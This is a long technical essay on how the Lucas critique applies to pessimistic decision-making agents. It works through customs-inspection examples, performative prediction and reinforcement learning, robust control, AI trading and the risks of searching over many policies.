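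Caravello, McKay and Wolf (2026), in *Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, find that the published evidence mostly concerns short-lived changes in interest rates. They fit several theoretical models to that evidence and use each one to extrapolate to lasting changes. The models' predictions are similar for short-lived changes but can differ for lasting ones. For example, they examine what the Federal Reserve could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021. In the standard models, announcements about future interest rates would have lowered inflation with little loss of output in the short run. In models where firms give little weight to the distant future when they set prices, this strategy would not have worked.

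A pessimistic central bank would include both kinds of model in U(π), because they fit the available evidence about equally well and neither can be excluded on that basis. The disagreement between them matters less for other decisions. When Caravello and colleagues asked how the Great Recession would have gone if interest rates could have fallen below zero, the evidence alone gave nearly the same answer as the evidence combined with the models.

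*A Semi-structural Methodology for Policy Counterfactuals* (Beraja, 2022) presents a method that needs fewer kinds of departure but more restrictions from theory. It works because many models that fit the data equally well under the old policy also predict the same effects for a new one. The economist has to impose enough restrictions to exclude models that predict different effects, but does not have to choose among the rest.

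It is easy to impose too few restrictions. *A Note on the Identification Step* (Keränen, 2026) shows that the worked example in Beraja's paper has one too few. Each equation in the example has twelve unknown coefficients. The data impose six conditions on them and theory adds six restrictions, which would determine the coefficients if all twelve were independent. However, two of the restrictions are equivalent, so there are only eleven independent conditions. One of the two excludes last period's interest rate from the equation, and the other excludes the random part of the bank's decisions. In this example, last period's rate and the random part affect the economy only by shifting the interest rate that the bank now sets, and a point on last period's rate always has 0.6 times the effect of a point of the random part.

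A family of models therefore fits the old regime perfectly. If the bank stops responding to output, a demand shock of 1 raises output on impact by 3.51 in the true model, compared with 1.70 under the old rule, and by 4.32 in another model from the family. With unlimited data from the old regime, U(μ) would shrink to a point, but U(π) would still contain both figures. Keränen's remedy is a check that economists can run before forecasting, using only the estimated relations and the proposed restrictions. In this example, a suitable seventh restriction on each equation is enough to pass the check.

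### A limit on the size of the response

A designer who lacks a theory of the response can still assume that it is not too large. Researchers in robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that deals with worst-case choice, call the resulting sets decision-dependent, because they change with the decision. In the customs example, the designer could assume that the smuggling rate changes by at most ε per unit of change in the inspection rate, starting from the old policy. For an inspection rate p below 50 per cent, U then contains smuggling rates up to

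0.0227 + ε × (0.5 − p)

No finite ε covers every pair of inspection rates, but a limit that applies only to changes from the old policy can be finite. Smuggling rises by 0.38 when the inspection rate is cut by 0.25, so the smallest correct limit is 0.38/0.25 = 1.52.

With ε = 1.6, the agent keeps opening half of all shipments. Opening 49 per cent would save 0.006 if smugglers didn't respond, but the worst-case cost would rise from 0.73 to 0.89. The actual cost is 0.70, the same as before the agency had the agent. With a fixed uncertainty set wide enough to include 40 per cent smuggling, the agent would have opened everything at a cost of 1, so making the set depend on the policy saves 0.30 per shipment. The best policy is to open 25 per cent of shipments, which would cost 0.55, but the agent doesn't choose it because U includes a smuggling rate of 42 per cent at that inspection rate, which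 would raise the cost to 6.59.

The agent's choice depends heavily on the assumed limit:

| Assumed limit ε | Inspection rate chosen | Guaranteed maximum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 0.03 | 30% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 7% | 0.66 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.46 | 8 |

The agent cuts inspections only when ε is below about 0.055, and it cuts them to below 25 per cent only when ε is below about 0.027. The limit of 0.03 is wrong by a factor of 50, but it gives the best result in the table. The agent happens to stop cutting at a rate where the extra smuggling has not begun, so the true environment is in the set it uses. The record comes from a single inspection rate, so it is equally consistent with all four limits.

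A correct limit may also become wrong when the policy changes. If the agency had been opening 30 per cent of shipments, smuggling would jump after a cut of only five points, and the smallest correct limit would be 0.38/0.05 = 7.6. An agent that kept the limit of 1.6 from the earlier policy would have a false guarantee.

Similar methods exist in performative prediction, the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they are meant to predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, start with a best guess at the data distribution that would follow the release of each possible model. They consider every distribution within a set distance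 of each guess and choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss. If the true distribution lies within that distance for every model, the chosen model's actual loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss.

Xue and Sun compare the cautious method with trusting the best guess. Their upper limit on the harm from trusting the guess depends on its largest error for any model, including models that nobody would choose. Their upper limit for the cautious method depends on the chosen distance and on how variable the losses are under the model that is truly best. Because these are only upper limits, the comparison suggests that the cautious method has an advantage but doesn't prove it.

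The distance is the same around every guess, so the quality of the guess matters. Suppose the customs agency guesses 2 per cent smuggling for every inspection rate. A distance large enough to allow 40 per cent smuggling when no shipments are inspected also allows 40 per cent when half are inspected. The worst case for opening half the shipments is then 4.50, and the agent opens them all. The result is the same as with a fixed uncertainty set.

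Now suppose the agency guesses a smuggling rate of 2 per cent for inspection rates of 25 per cent or more, and 35 per cent for lower inspection rates. A much smaller distance from the guess is then enough to include the true rate of 40 per cent at the lower inspection rates, and at the higher ones it adds smuggling rates only up to 3.6 per cent. The agent then chooses 25 per cent inspection, which is the best policy. But to make that guess, the agency has to know where the threshold is, which requires either a theory of what shippers want or experience of crossing the threshold.

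### Data from several deployments

Each new deployment gives the agent data on one more environment. How much the agent can learn from this about other environments depends on how the environment responds to the policy. Xue and Sun describe a case in which the average of the data shifts in proportion to the settings of the deployed model. For a model with 20 adjustable settings, 21 suitably varied deployments would be enough to determine the response, apart from sampling error. In the customs example, however, the agent would see the same 2 per cent smuggling in any number of deployments with inspection rates of 25 per cent or more.

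A designer who plans to deploy several policies can aim for a performatively stable policy, like the one that the subscription service's agent settled on, or for a performatively optimal one. An optimal policy has the highest value of all when each policy runs in the environment that it produces itself:

π maximises V^π(P_π)

Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. The designer deploys a policy, lets the agent find the best policy for the resulting environment, and sees whether the two are the same. To check that a policy is optimal, the designer has to know how well every alternative would do in the environment it would produce.

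*Performative Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the difference with two actions, a and b, and a policy that chooses a with probability θ. The reward is ½ − εθ for a and ½ + εθ for b. Always choosing b is stable, since both actions then earn ½ and the agent has no reason to change. But a policy that chooses a a quarter of the time earns ½ + ε/8 on average. Action b is better in the environment that this policy produces, so an agent that retrained there would always choose b and lose the gain.

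#### Repeated retraining

The usual way to look for a stable policy is to deploy a policy, wait for people to adjust, retrain on the new data as if the environment were fixed, and repeat. In the customs example, this cycle never settles. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared time the agent spends on each state-action pair. Here λ is the strength of the penalty, not Lucas's policy parameter. The penalty is smallest when the agent divides its time equally among the pairs, so it discourages extreme policies.

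For the customs agency, the penalty on an inspection rate p is (λ/2) × (p² + (1 − p)²). When 2 per cent of shippers smuggle, the agent's best choice is

p = 0.5 − 0.3/λ

With a penalty of λ = 2, the agency opens 35 per cent of shipments. Smuggling stays at 2 per cent, retraining doesn't change the inspection rate, and the cost settles at 0.61. With λ = 1, the agency opens 20 per cent, smuggling rises to 40 per cent, and the cost is 6.60. After retraining, the agency opens every shipment, smuggling falls, and the agency goes back to opening 20 per cent. The smallest penalty that works is 1.2, which happens to produce the optimal inspection rate of 25 per cent, but the agency could not identify that value from its old data.

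The paper proves that retraining settles on a stable policy, for the problem with the penalty, if the environment's sensitivity is small enough compared with λ. With S states, the condition is

λ > 12·S^(3/2) × (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transition probabilities. This is very demanding. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p = 0.01, λ has to be about 34,000. The penalty would then be at least 420,000, while the total reward cannot exceed 10. An agent like that would pay almost no attention to reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may settle with a far smaller penalty, though without a guarantee from this theorem.

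The agent also needs enough data in every round. It observes each new environment only through the policy it has just deployed, so each round is a new offline learning problem with that policy as the behaviour policy. The proof for finite data therefore assumes that the data from each deployment cover what the best policy for the new environment would do.

The paper's experiments are simulations on a small grid. One agent chooses the direction in which a shared character moves, and a majority of the other agents can overrule it by taking a small penalty. The first agent retrains repeatedly, and the others adjust to its latest policy. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when the others responded very abruptly. With a gentler response, it settled only if λ was large enough. An agent that retrained on sampled journeys, without full knowledge of the new environment, ended up near the stable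 policy, and more samples brought it closer.

#### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* presents the first method proven to approach the optimal policy in a number of steps that does not grow explosively with the required accuracy. The agent makes a small random change to its policy and also tries the opposite change. It measures each version's value in the environment it produces, then moves towards the better one. After many such comparisons, it can estimate how the value changes with the policy, including the effect of people's response, which retraining leaves out.

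The proof assumes that the environment changes smoothly with the policy, that the agent visits every state often enough under any policy, and that a penalty on extreme policies is strong enough compared with the environment's response. The number of trials needed grows roughly as one over the fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials. In a simulated environment, the method did better than repeated retraining.

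Each trial with real people has to last until they have adjusted. If shippers took a month to adjust, 1,000 trials run one after another would take more than 80 years. Running trials in several ports at once would be quicker, if shippers in one port did not react to what happened in another.

Small trials can also do harm. The customs agency would gradually cut its inspection rate from 50 per cent, because each cut saves a little. At 25 per cent it would compare 26 with 24 per cent, and the trial at 24 per cent would bring the smugglers back. The method would correctly move back towards more inspection, but only after the smuggling had occurred. The jump in smuggling also violates the smoothness assumption, so the proof does not apply here.

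#### Mixtures of policies

Mandal drops the limit on sensitivity and lets the agent draw its policy at random from a mixture before each run. People see the drawn policy and respond to it. The mixture is stable if no single policy would have done better on average in the same environments. When only the rewards respond to the policy, an agent can get arbitrarily close to a stable mixture, however abrupt the response.

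A policy can be stable in this sense and still perform poorly. Suppose that the customs agency draws an inspection rate each day and shippers learn it before they pack. The only nearly stable mixtures use rates very close to the 25 per cent threshold, slightly below it on about 8 per cent of days and at or just above it on the others. Across all days, about 5 per cent of shipments then contain contraband, so letting a shipment through costs the same on average as opening it, and no fixed inspection rate would do better in those environments. The average cost is about 1, compared with 0.70 before the agency had an agent and 0.55 if it opened 25 per cent of shipments every day.

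When the transition probabilities also depend on the policy, mixtures may not be enough. Mandal distinguishes local stability, where no small change to the policy would help, from global stability, where no other policy would. His algorithm approaches local stability in any environment. But in one of his examples, the agent has to survive a series of stages, each with one safe action and one risky one. Which action is safe depends on the environment, and the environment is always the one in which the agent's policy does worse.

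Suppose there are ten stages and the risk is 20 per cent. An agent that chooses almost evenly at every stage survives about 35 per cent of the time in either environment. If it faces the two environments equally often, a small shift towards one action gains as much in one environment as it loses in the other, so the mixture is locally stable. But an agent that always chose the same action would be certain to survive in one environment and have an 11 per cent chance in the other, for an average of about 55 per cent.

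For global stability, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference. After enough rounds, his algorithm comes within γε_P/(1 − γ)³ of a stable mixture. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, and the maximum value is 10. He also proves that an agent with only sampled results cannot avoid some shortfall, but this is far smaller, about 0.011, so it is unclear whether even slight changes in the transition probabilities make much difference to what an agent can achieve by repeated deployment.

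## Where the analogy between economies and pessimistic agents breaks down

Lucas wrote about governments. Unlike a government, a pessimistic agent allows for errors in its estimates, may work where nobody responds to it, and may be too small for anyone to notice. These differences mostly limit the cases his argument covers. But the agent can also search through a very large number of policies, which makes its position worse than a government's.

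### Hedging against the wrong errors

The models Lucas criticised used a single value for each coefficient, so a government that relied on them had no protection if the values were wrong. A pessimistic agent hedges against such errors, and economists have tried something similar. If this hedging also protected the agent against people's responses to its policy, Lucas's argument would be a poor precedent for pessimistic agents.

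Their method is robust control, which engineers began to develop in the mid-1970s, after policies designed for a supposedly correct model had sometimes performed badly. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, adapt it to economics. The decision maker starts from one approximating model:

next state = A × state + B × action + C × (random shock + v)

In the approximating model, v is zero. An imaginary opponent picks the v that does the most harm but is penalized for moving it away from zero. The decision maker chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. A lower penalty allows for a wider range of errors and leads to a more cautious policy.

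In *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) let v depend on everything that has happened so far, including the parts of the state that the decision maker influences, and cap the total size of v over time. The set therefore contains environments that react to past actions, as shippers do when they count inspections. Hedging meets Lucas's objection if people respond in this way and their response is small enough to fit under the cap.

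The cap is usually too low for that. Hansen and Sargent suggest allowing for models that past data could not easily have told apart from the approximating one. They measure the distance between two models by relative entropy, which for a smuggling rate q and the customs agency's estimate of 2 per cent is

q × ln( q / 0.02 ) + (1 − q) × ln( (1 − q) / 0.98 )

This is about 0.00018 for a rate of 2.27 per cent, the upper limit of the agency's interval, and about 5,000 times as large, 0.90, for a rate of 40 per cent. Ten uninspected shipments would usually be enough to tell a rate of 40 per cent from one of 2 per cent, so a set of models that are hard to detect excludes the 40 per cent rate. But the agency's record could never have contained ten uninspected shipments, since inspections kept smuggling rare.

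Hansen and Sargent also describe a second kind of error, which nobody could detect even in an infinitely long record from an equilibrium. This error is closer to the customs agency's problem. However, they illustrate their robust rules with a model of monetary policy in which the public looks only backwards, and they note that a public that looks ahead would be more interesting.

In *Avoiding Nash Inflation*, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2003) applied worst-case methods to a central bank that makes the mistake Lucas described. The bank keeps re-estimating a Phillips curve, giving more weight to recent data, and chooses the inflation rate that looks best. When inflation is low, the curve looks exploitable, so the bank creates inflation until people expect it, and inflation then stays high. Eventually a run of shocks misleads the bank into thinking the economy has changed, so it brings inflation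 down and the cycle starts again. Sargent proposed this model in 1999 to explain why American inflation rose in the 1970s and fell in the early 1980s.

Allowing for ordinary statistical uncertainty in the coefficients made almost no difference to the bank's performance. Guarding against unspecified kinds of error made the cycles worse. Guarding against the worst values that particular coefficients could take within fixed bounds helped in some cases.

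A simplified version shows how hedging can backfire. Unemployment is 5 per cent whenever inflation matches expectations, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by one point. The bank wants to minimise the sum of the squares of unemployment and inflation, and it believes that

unemployment = 5 − b × (inflation − recent inflation)

Inflation starts at zero. The bank acts on this belief, people adjust, and the process repeats until inflation settles.

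| What the bank guards against | Final inflation | Final unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (b = 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Unemployment 1 point higher than predicted | 6% | 5% |
| A value of b as low as 0.5 | 2.5% | 5% |
| A value of b as low as 0 | 0% | 5% |

A bank that fears higher unemployment creates more inflation to reduce it, and people then come to expect that inflation. If the bank instead doubts b, it creates less inflation, because b is the relation that its own policy undermines. Hedging therefore weakens the precedent only if the designer already suspects which relation people's response will change.

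### Environments in which nobody responds

Lucas's argument relies on the fact that economies consist of people who make plans. It doesn't apply to an agent that controls the cutting speed of a lathe, because metal behaves the same way under every policy. P_π then equals P_μ, and the ordinary guarantee holds. Trivedi and colleagues criticise AI research for assuming a fixed world, but they still expect methods based on that assumption to work in narrow domains.

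It can be hard to tell which cases these are, because people often work alongside the machine. Trivedi and colleagues imagine hospitals where AI systems routinely help read scans. Junior radiologists learn from the system's annotations, senior ones lose skills they no longer practise, and doctors catch fewer of the system's errors. Suppose the system misses 5 per cent of tumours and, in the old record, doctors catch 60 per cent of those it misses. The hospital would expect to overlook 2 per cent of tumours. If doctors later catch only 20 per cent of the system's misses, it will overlook 4 per cent. The doctors adapt without looking ahead or trying to exploit the system, so a designer has to check for unplanned adaptation in the environment as well as for planning.

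On the other hand, people who do plan may not respond to a change in policy. Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, argue that the critique fails if households and firms use robust rules themselves. A rule designed for a range of government policies doesn't have to change when the government switches between policies in that range. For instance, a firm that keeps raising output while its stocks are below target can reach the target under many tax rules without knowing any of them. Marcellino and Salmon accept that the critique still applies to policies outside the range, so its importance depends on how robust people's rules are.

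The shippers who weigh the odds could be pessimists too. Smuggling is worth 1 − 4p to them, where p is the inspection rate. A shipper who considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent possible faces a worst case of −3 and stays honest, even if the agency has stopped all inspections. But a shipper who learns from experience will narrow that range. After 11 unopened crates in a row, a one-sided 95 per cent interval for the inspection rate lies below 25 per cent, so smuggling looks profitable even in the worst case.

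A robust public may also respond to changes in how variable events are. In the linear models that Hansen and Sargent study, which include two of Lucas's three examples, an ordinary decision maker ignores such changes and acts on a forecast in the same way however uncertain it is. A robust decision maker takes the uncertainty into account, so its decision rule can change when the variability does.

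### The direction of the response

Lucas's theory can predict which way a coefficient will move. Marcellino and Salmon give a case in which people's behaviour next period is γ times the policy they now expect for that period. If a fraction λ of today's policy normally carries over to the next period, an economist who compares behaviour with the previous period's policy finds a coefficient of γλ. With γ = 0.5, a fall in λ from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the coefficient from 0.45 to 0.20. Even an economist who knew only that γ was positive could predict that a fall in λ would lower the coefficient.

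A worst-case set contains no such prediction. It doesn't even determine whether a cautious decision maker should do more or less than usual. In earlier work with an estimated model of the American economy, Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that rules designed to withstand unspecified errors were more aggressive than the ordinary optimal rule, while those designed to withstand errors about the economy's dynamics were less aggressive.

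An agent that doesn't know in which direction people will respond to a new policy can miss safe improvements. Suppose that each smuggled shipment that gets through costs the customs agency 100 instead of 20, and that its officers can open at most 60 per cent of crates. As before, an agent that assumes nothing about how shippers respond has to allow for 100 per cent smuggling at any new inspection rate. The worst-case cost of opening 60 per cent is then 40.60 per shipment, so the agent keeps to the old 50 per cent. If the designer adds an assumption that more inspection never increases smuggling, the worst-case cost at 60 per cent falls to 1.51, compared with 1.64 at 50 per cent. The agent can then safely raise the inspection rate without knowing how strongly shippers will respond.

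A theory may get the direction of an effect wrong, so a guarantee that doesn't depend on one could be more reliable. For example, more inspections might drive honest shippers to a faster port, leaving a larger share of smugglers among those who remain. This is a good reason to doubt a particular theory, but without any theory the agent can safely choose very few policies. Lucas's warning therefore applies to agents more easily than his remedy does.

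### One agent and many copies

When a central bank changes its policy, it affects everyone who borrows or saves. A single trading program in a large market may have no noticeable effect on prices, in which case data from an earlier policy remain a good guide to the prices it will face. The analogy therefore holds only for agents large enough to change their environment, but developers can run the same model in many places at once, and the copies together may be large enough.

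Shimao (2026), in *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, studies this difference in a model of a financial market. Each investor combines a private clue about an asset with an algorithm's analysis of public data. No single account can move the price, but an algorithm that many accounts use can. Shimao separates three stages:

1. The new algorithm, trained on the old market, trades for the first time.
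2. Every algorithm stays fixed, but the new prices enter the public record that the algorithms read, so their forecasts and orders change.
3. Investors retrain their algorithms on data from the changed market.

Shimao measures how clearly prices reveal investors' private news rather than unrelated buying and selling. In one calculation, this measure falls from 2.47 before the new algorithm arrives to 2.26 when it first trades and 2.07 after retraining. About half of the decline happens before anyone has had time to respond. Because the algorithm analyzes public data better, investors rely less on their private news, so less of it reaches the price. In another example, much of the later decline comes from investors who never bought the better algorithm but retrained on prices that its users had changed.

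The benefit of upgrading to the better algorithm falls from 0.0233 to 0.0102, in the model's units of money, as more investors adopt it. An investor could use data from the old market to estimate the benefit correctly for one account, but a developer who used that estimate to sell the algorithm to everyone would be promising more than twice what the next buyer would gain in the changed market. In a separate experiment with trained neural networks, the benefit falls by 44 per cent.

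The algorithm is still worth having in both cases, and investors without it learn more from prices than before. Shimao's investors also act on their fitted forecasts instead of planning for the worst case, so the figures illustrate the effect of scale but don't measure how much a pessimistic agent would lose.

Being small doesn't protect an agent either if others have a reason to seek it out. Suppose that one port handles 1,000 of a country's 100,000 daily shipments and stops inspecting them. If smugglers elsewhere divert 1 per cent of the country's shipments to that port, its traffic doubles and about half of it is contraband. The port's small size makes this worse, because the same number of diverted shipments would be a smaller share of a larger port's traffic.

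### Whether a new agent is a new regime

Some economists have questioned whether governments change regimes in the way Lucas imagined. If people know that governments sometimes change their rules, rational expectations require them to assign probabilities to the rules that might come next. In the early 1980s, Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon objected that the method of Lucas and Sargent accounts carefully for how people respond to the present rule but assumes that they ignore the process that changes rules. Grossman writes in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (1984) that Sargent admitted the contradiction but defended the method, arguing that a model that also explained every change of rule would leave economists with no free choice to advise on.

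When the American economist Christopher Sims wrote *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models* (1982), many academic economists thought that policy analysis should only compare rules. Sims replied that a rule that a government can change is itself a policy action, a point he restated in *Monetary Policy Models* (2007). *A rational expectations framework for short-run policy analysis* adds that setting a rule's parameters at some value and keeping them there is just another path for a policy variable. Lucas had said that economists could not usefully predict the effects of such a path.

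Grossman shows why this matters for forecasts. In his example, fewer students start an engineering course when it costs more, but more of them start now if they expect the cost to rise next year. With coefficients chosen only for illustration,

graduates = constant − 10 × cost now + 6 × expected cost next year

If the cost rises by 1 and everyone expects the rise to last one year, the number of graduates falls by 10. It falls by 4 if everyone expects the rise to be permanent, and by 7 if people expect half of any rise to remain the next year. Data from a regime in which costs vary only from year to year give the figure of 10, and Lucas and Sargent's method gives 4. Neither figure is right if people expect rules to last for a while and then change.

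Grossman therefore separates what would happen if a different rule had always been in force from what will happen if the rule changes now. P_π describes the first case, in which people have fully adjusted to π. If an agent's owner replaces it often, it may never face P_π. For example, a smuggler who has to spend 10 to find a supplier and gains 1 from each successful shipment will not start smuggling if inspections stop for only eight shipments.

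A result in *Practical Policy Evaluation* (Kocherlakota, 2018) can help judge whether replacing human officials with an agent counts as a change of regime. Kocherlakota considers a policymaker who makes one decision in a long series. The policymaker's aims vary in ways the public cannot see, and by enough to produce any possible choice. The public can therefore attribute any choice to unusual aims, so it never changes its beliefs about the policymaker's strategy. If the variation in aims affects the economy only through the choices, the policymaker can estimate from past data how results depended on choices, and then make the choice with the best estimated result, without running into Lucas's problem.

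A customs officer who lets one more crate through is in this position, but an agent that stops all inspections is not. Kocherlakota's public is certain of the policymaker's strategy, while real shippers would have at least a little doubt. If a shipper starts out thinking there is one chance in 1,000 that inspections have stopped, each unopened crate doubles the odds, and after ten in a row the chance is slightly over one half. The shipper then expects an inspection rate of just under 25 per cent, and smuggling becomes worthwhile. A shipper who started with one chance in a million would reach the same point after 20 crates.

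Sims's argument suggests a better way to describe the agent's problem. As Marcellino and Salmon explain it, a model whose data contain too little variation in policy is poorly estimated but not wrong in principle. In the same way, a designer can treat the policy in force as part of the environment's state. The agent then fails because its data contain only one value of that part of the state. Records of earlier policy changes could fill some of the gap. If many ports had changed chief officers, and each officer had inspected between 30 and 70 per cent of crates, the agency could estimate how shippers respond to a new appointment. Grossman points out that such forecasts don't require a theory of what people want. They would help with an agent that opens 45 per cent of crates, but not with one that opens none, because no officer's inspection rate was close to zero.

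The objection has less force for agents than for governments. Sims expected true regime changes to be rare, partly because a government's next policy usually resembles something the public has already considered possible. A company, by contrast, can replace a human procedure overnight with an agent whose policy no person has ever followed. The Lucas critique therefore applies more strongly the more an agent's policy differs from what officials already do.

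### Searching through many policies

Officials usually compare a handful of proposals, while an agent may search millions of policies for the one with the highest predicted value, so it is likely to find a new policy. That policy may score highly because the model leaves out a response to it.

For example, suppose that one policy in 1,000 exploits a pattern that people would abandon once the policy was in force. Such a policy looks much better than every ordinary policy on the old data, but is much worse in practice. Officials who compare ten proposals have about a 1 per cent chance of including one. An agent that compares 10,000 is almost certain to include one, and will choose it. Pessimism does not prevent this if the old data cover the actions well, because it guards only against estimation error.

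Searching over policies is not always harmful. In the next table, the policies' actual values and the model's errors from ignoring people's response each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of the actual values, and all figures are differences from the average policy.

| Policies compared | Predicted value of the chosen policy | Its actual value |
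|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The overestimate grows as the agent compares more policies, which makes a guarantee based on the predictions less reliable, but the chosen policy also gets better.

This changes if policies with larger predicted gains provoke stronger responses. Trivedi and colleagues argue that they do because people adapt faster the harder a policy exploits their past patterns. Suppose a predicted gain of g provokes a response that reduces it by g²/4. A predicted gain of 2 then becomes an actual gain of 1, a predicted gain of 4 becomes zero, and a predicted gain of 6 becomes a loss of 3. An agent that searches more thoroughly finds larger predicted gains and ends up with worse results. Trivedi and colleagues also expect the difference between predicted and actual performance to matter more for more capable systems.

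Governments can optimise too. Sargent's central bank chooses the policy that looks best on an estimated curve, and it creates high inflation although it has only one number to choose. An agent differs only in degree, but that difference makes Lucas's warning more serious for an agent than for a government with a short list of proposals. A designer can reduce the danger by giving the agent fewer policies to choose from. In the harmless case in the table, comparing ten policies instead of a million would reduce the overestimate from 3.4 to 1.1, but would also give up about two thirds of the actual gain.
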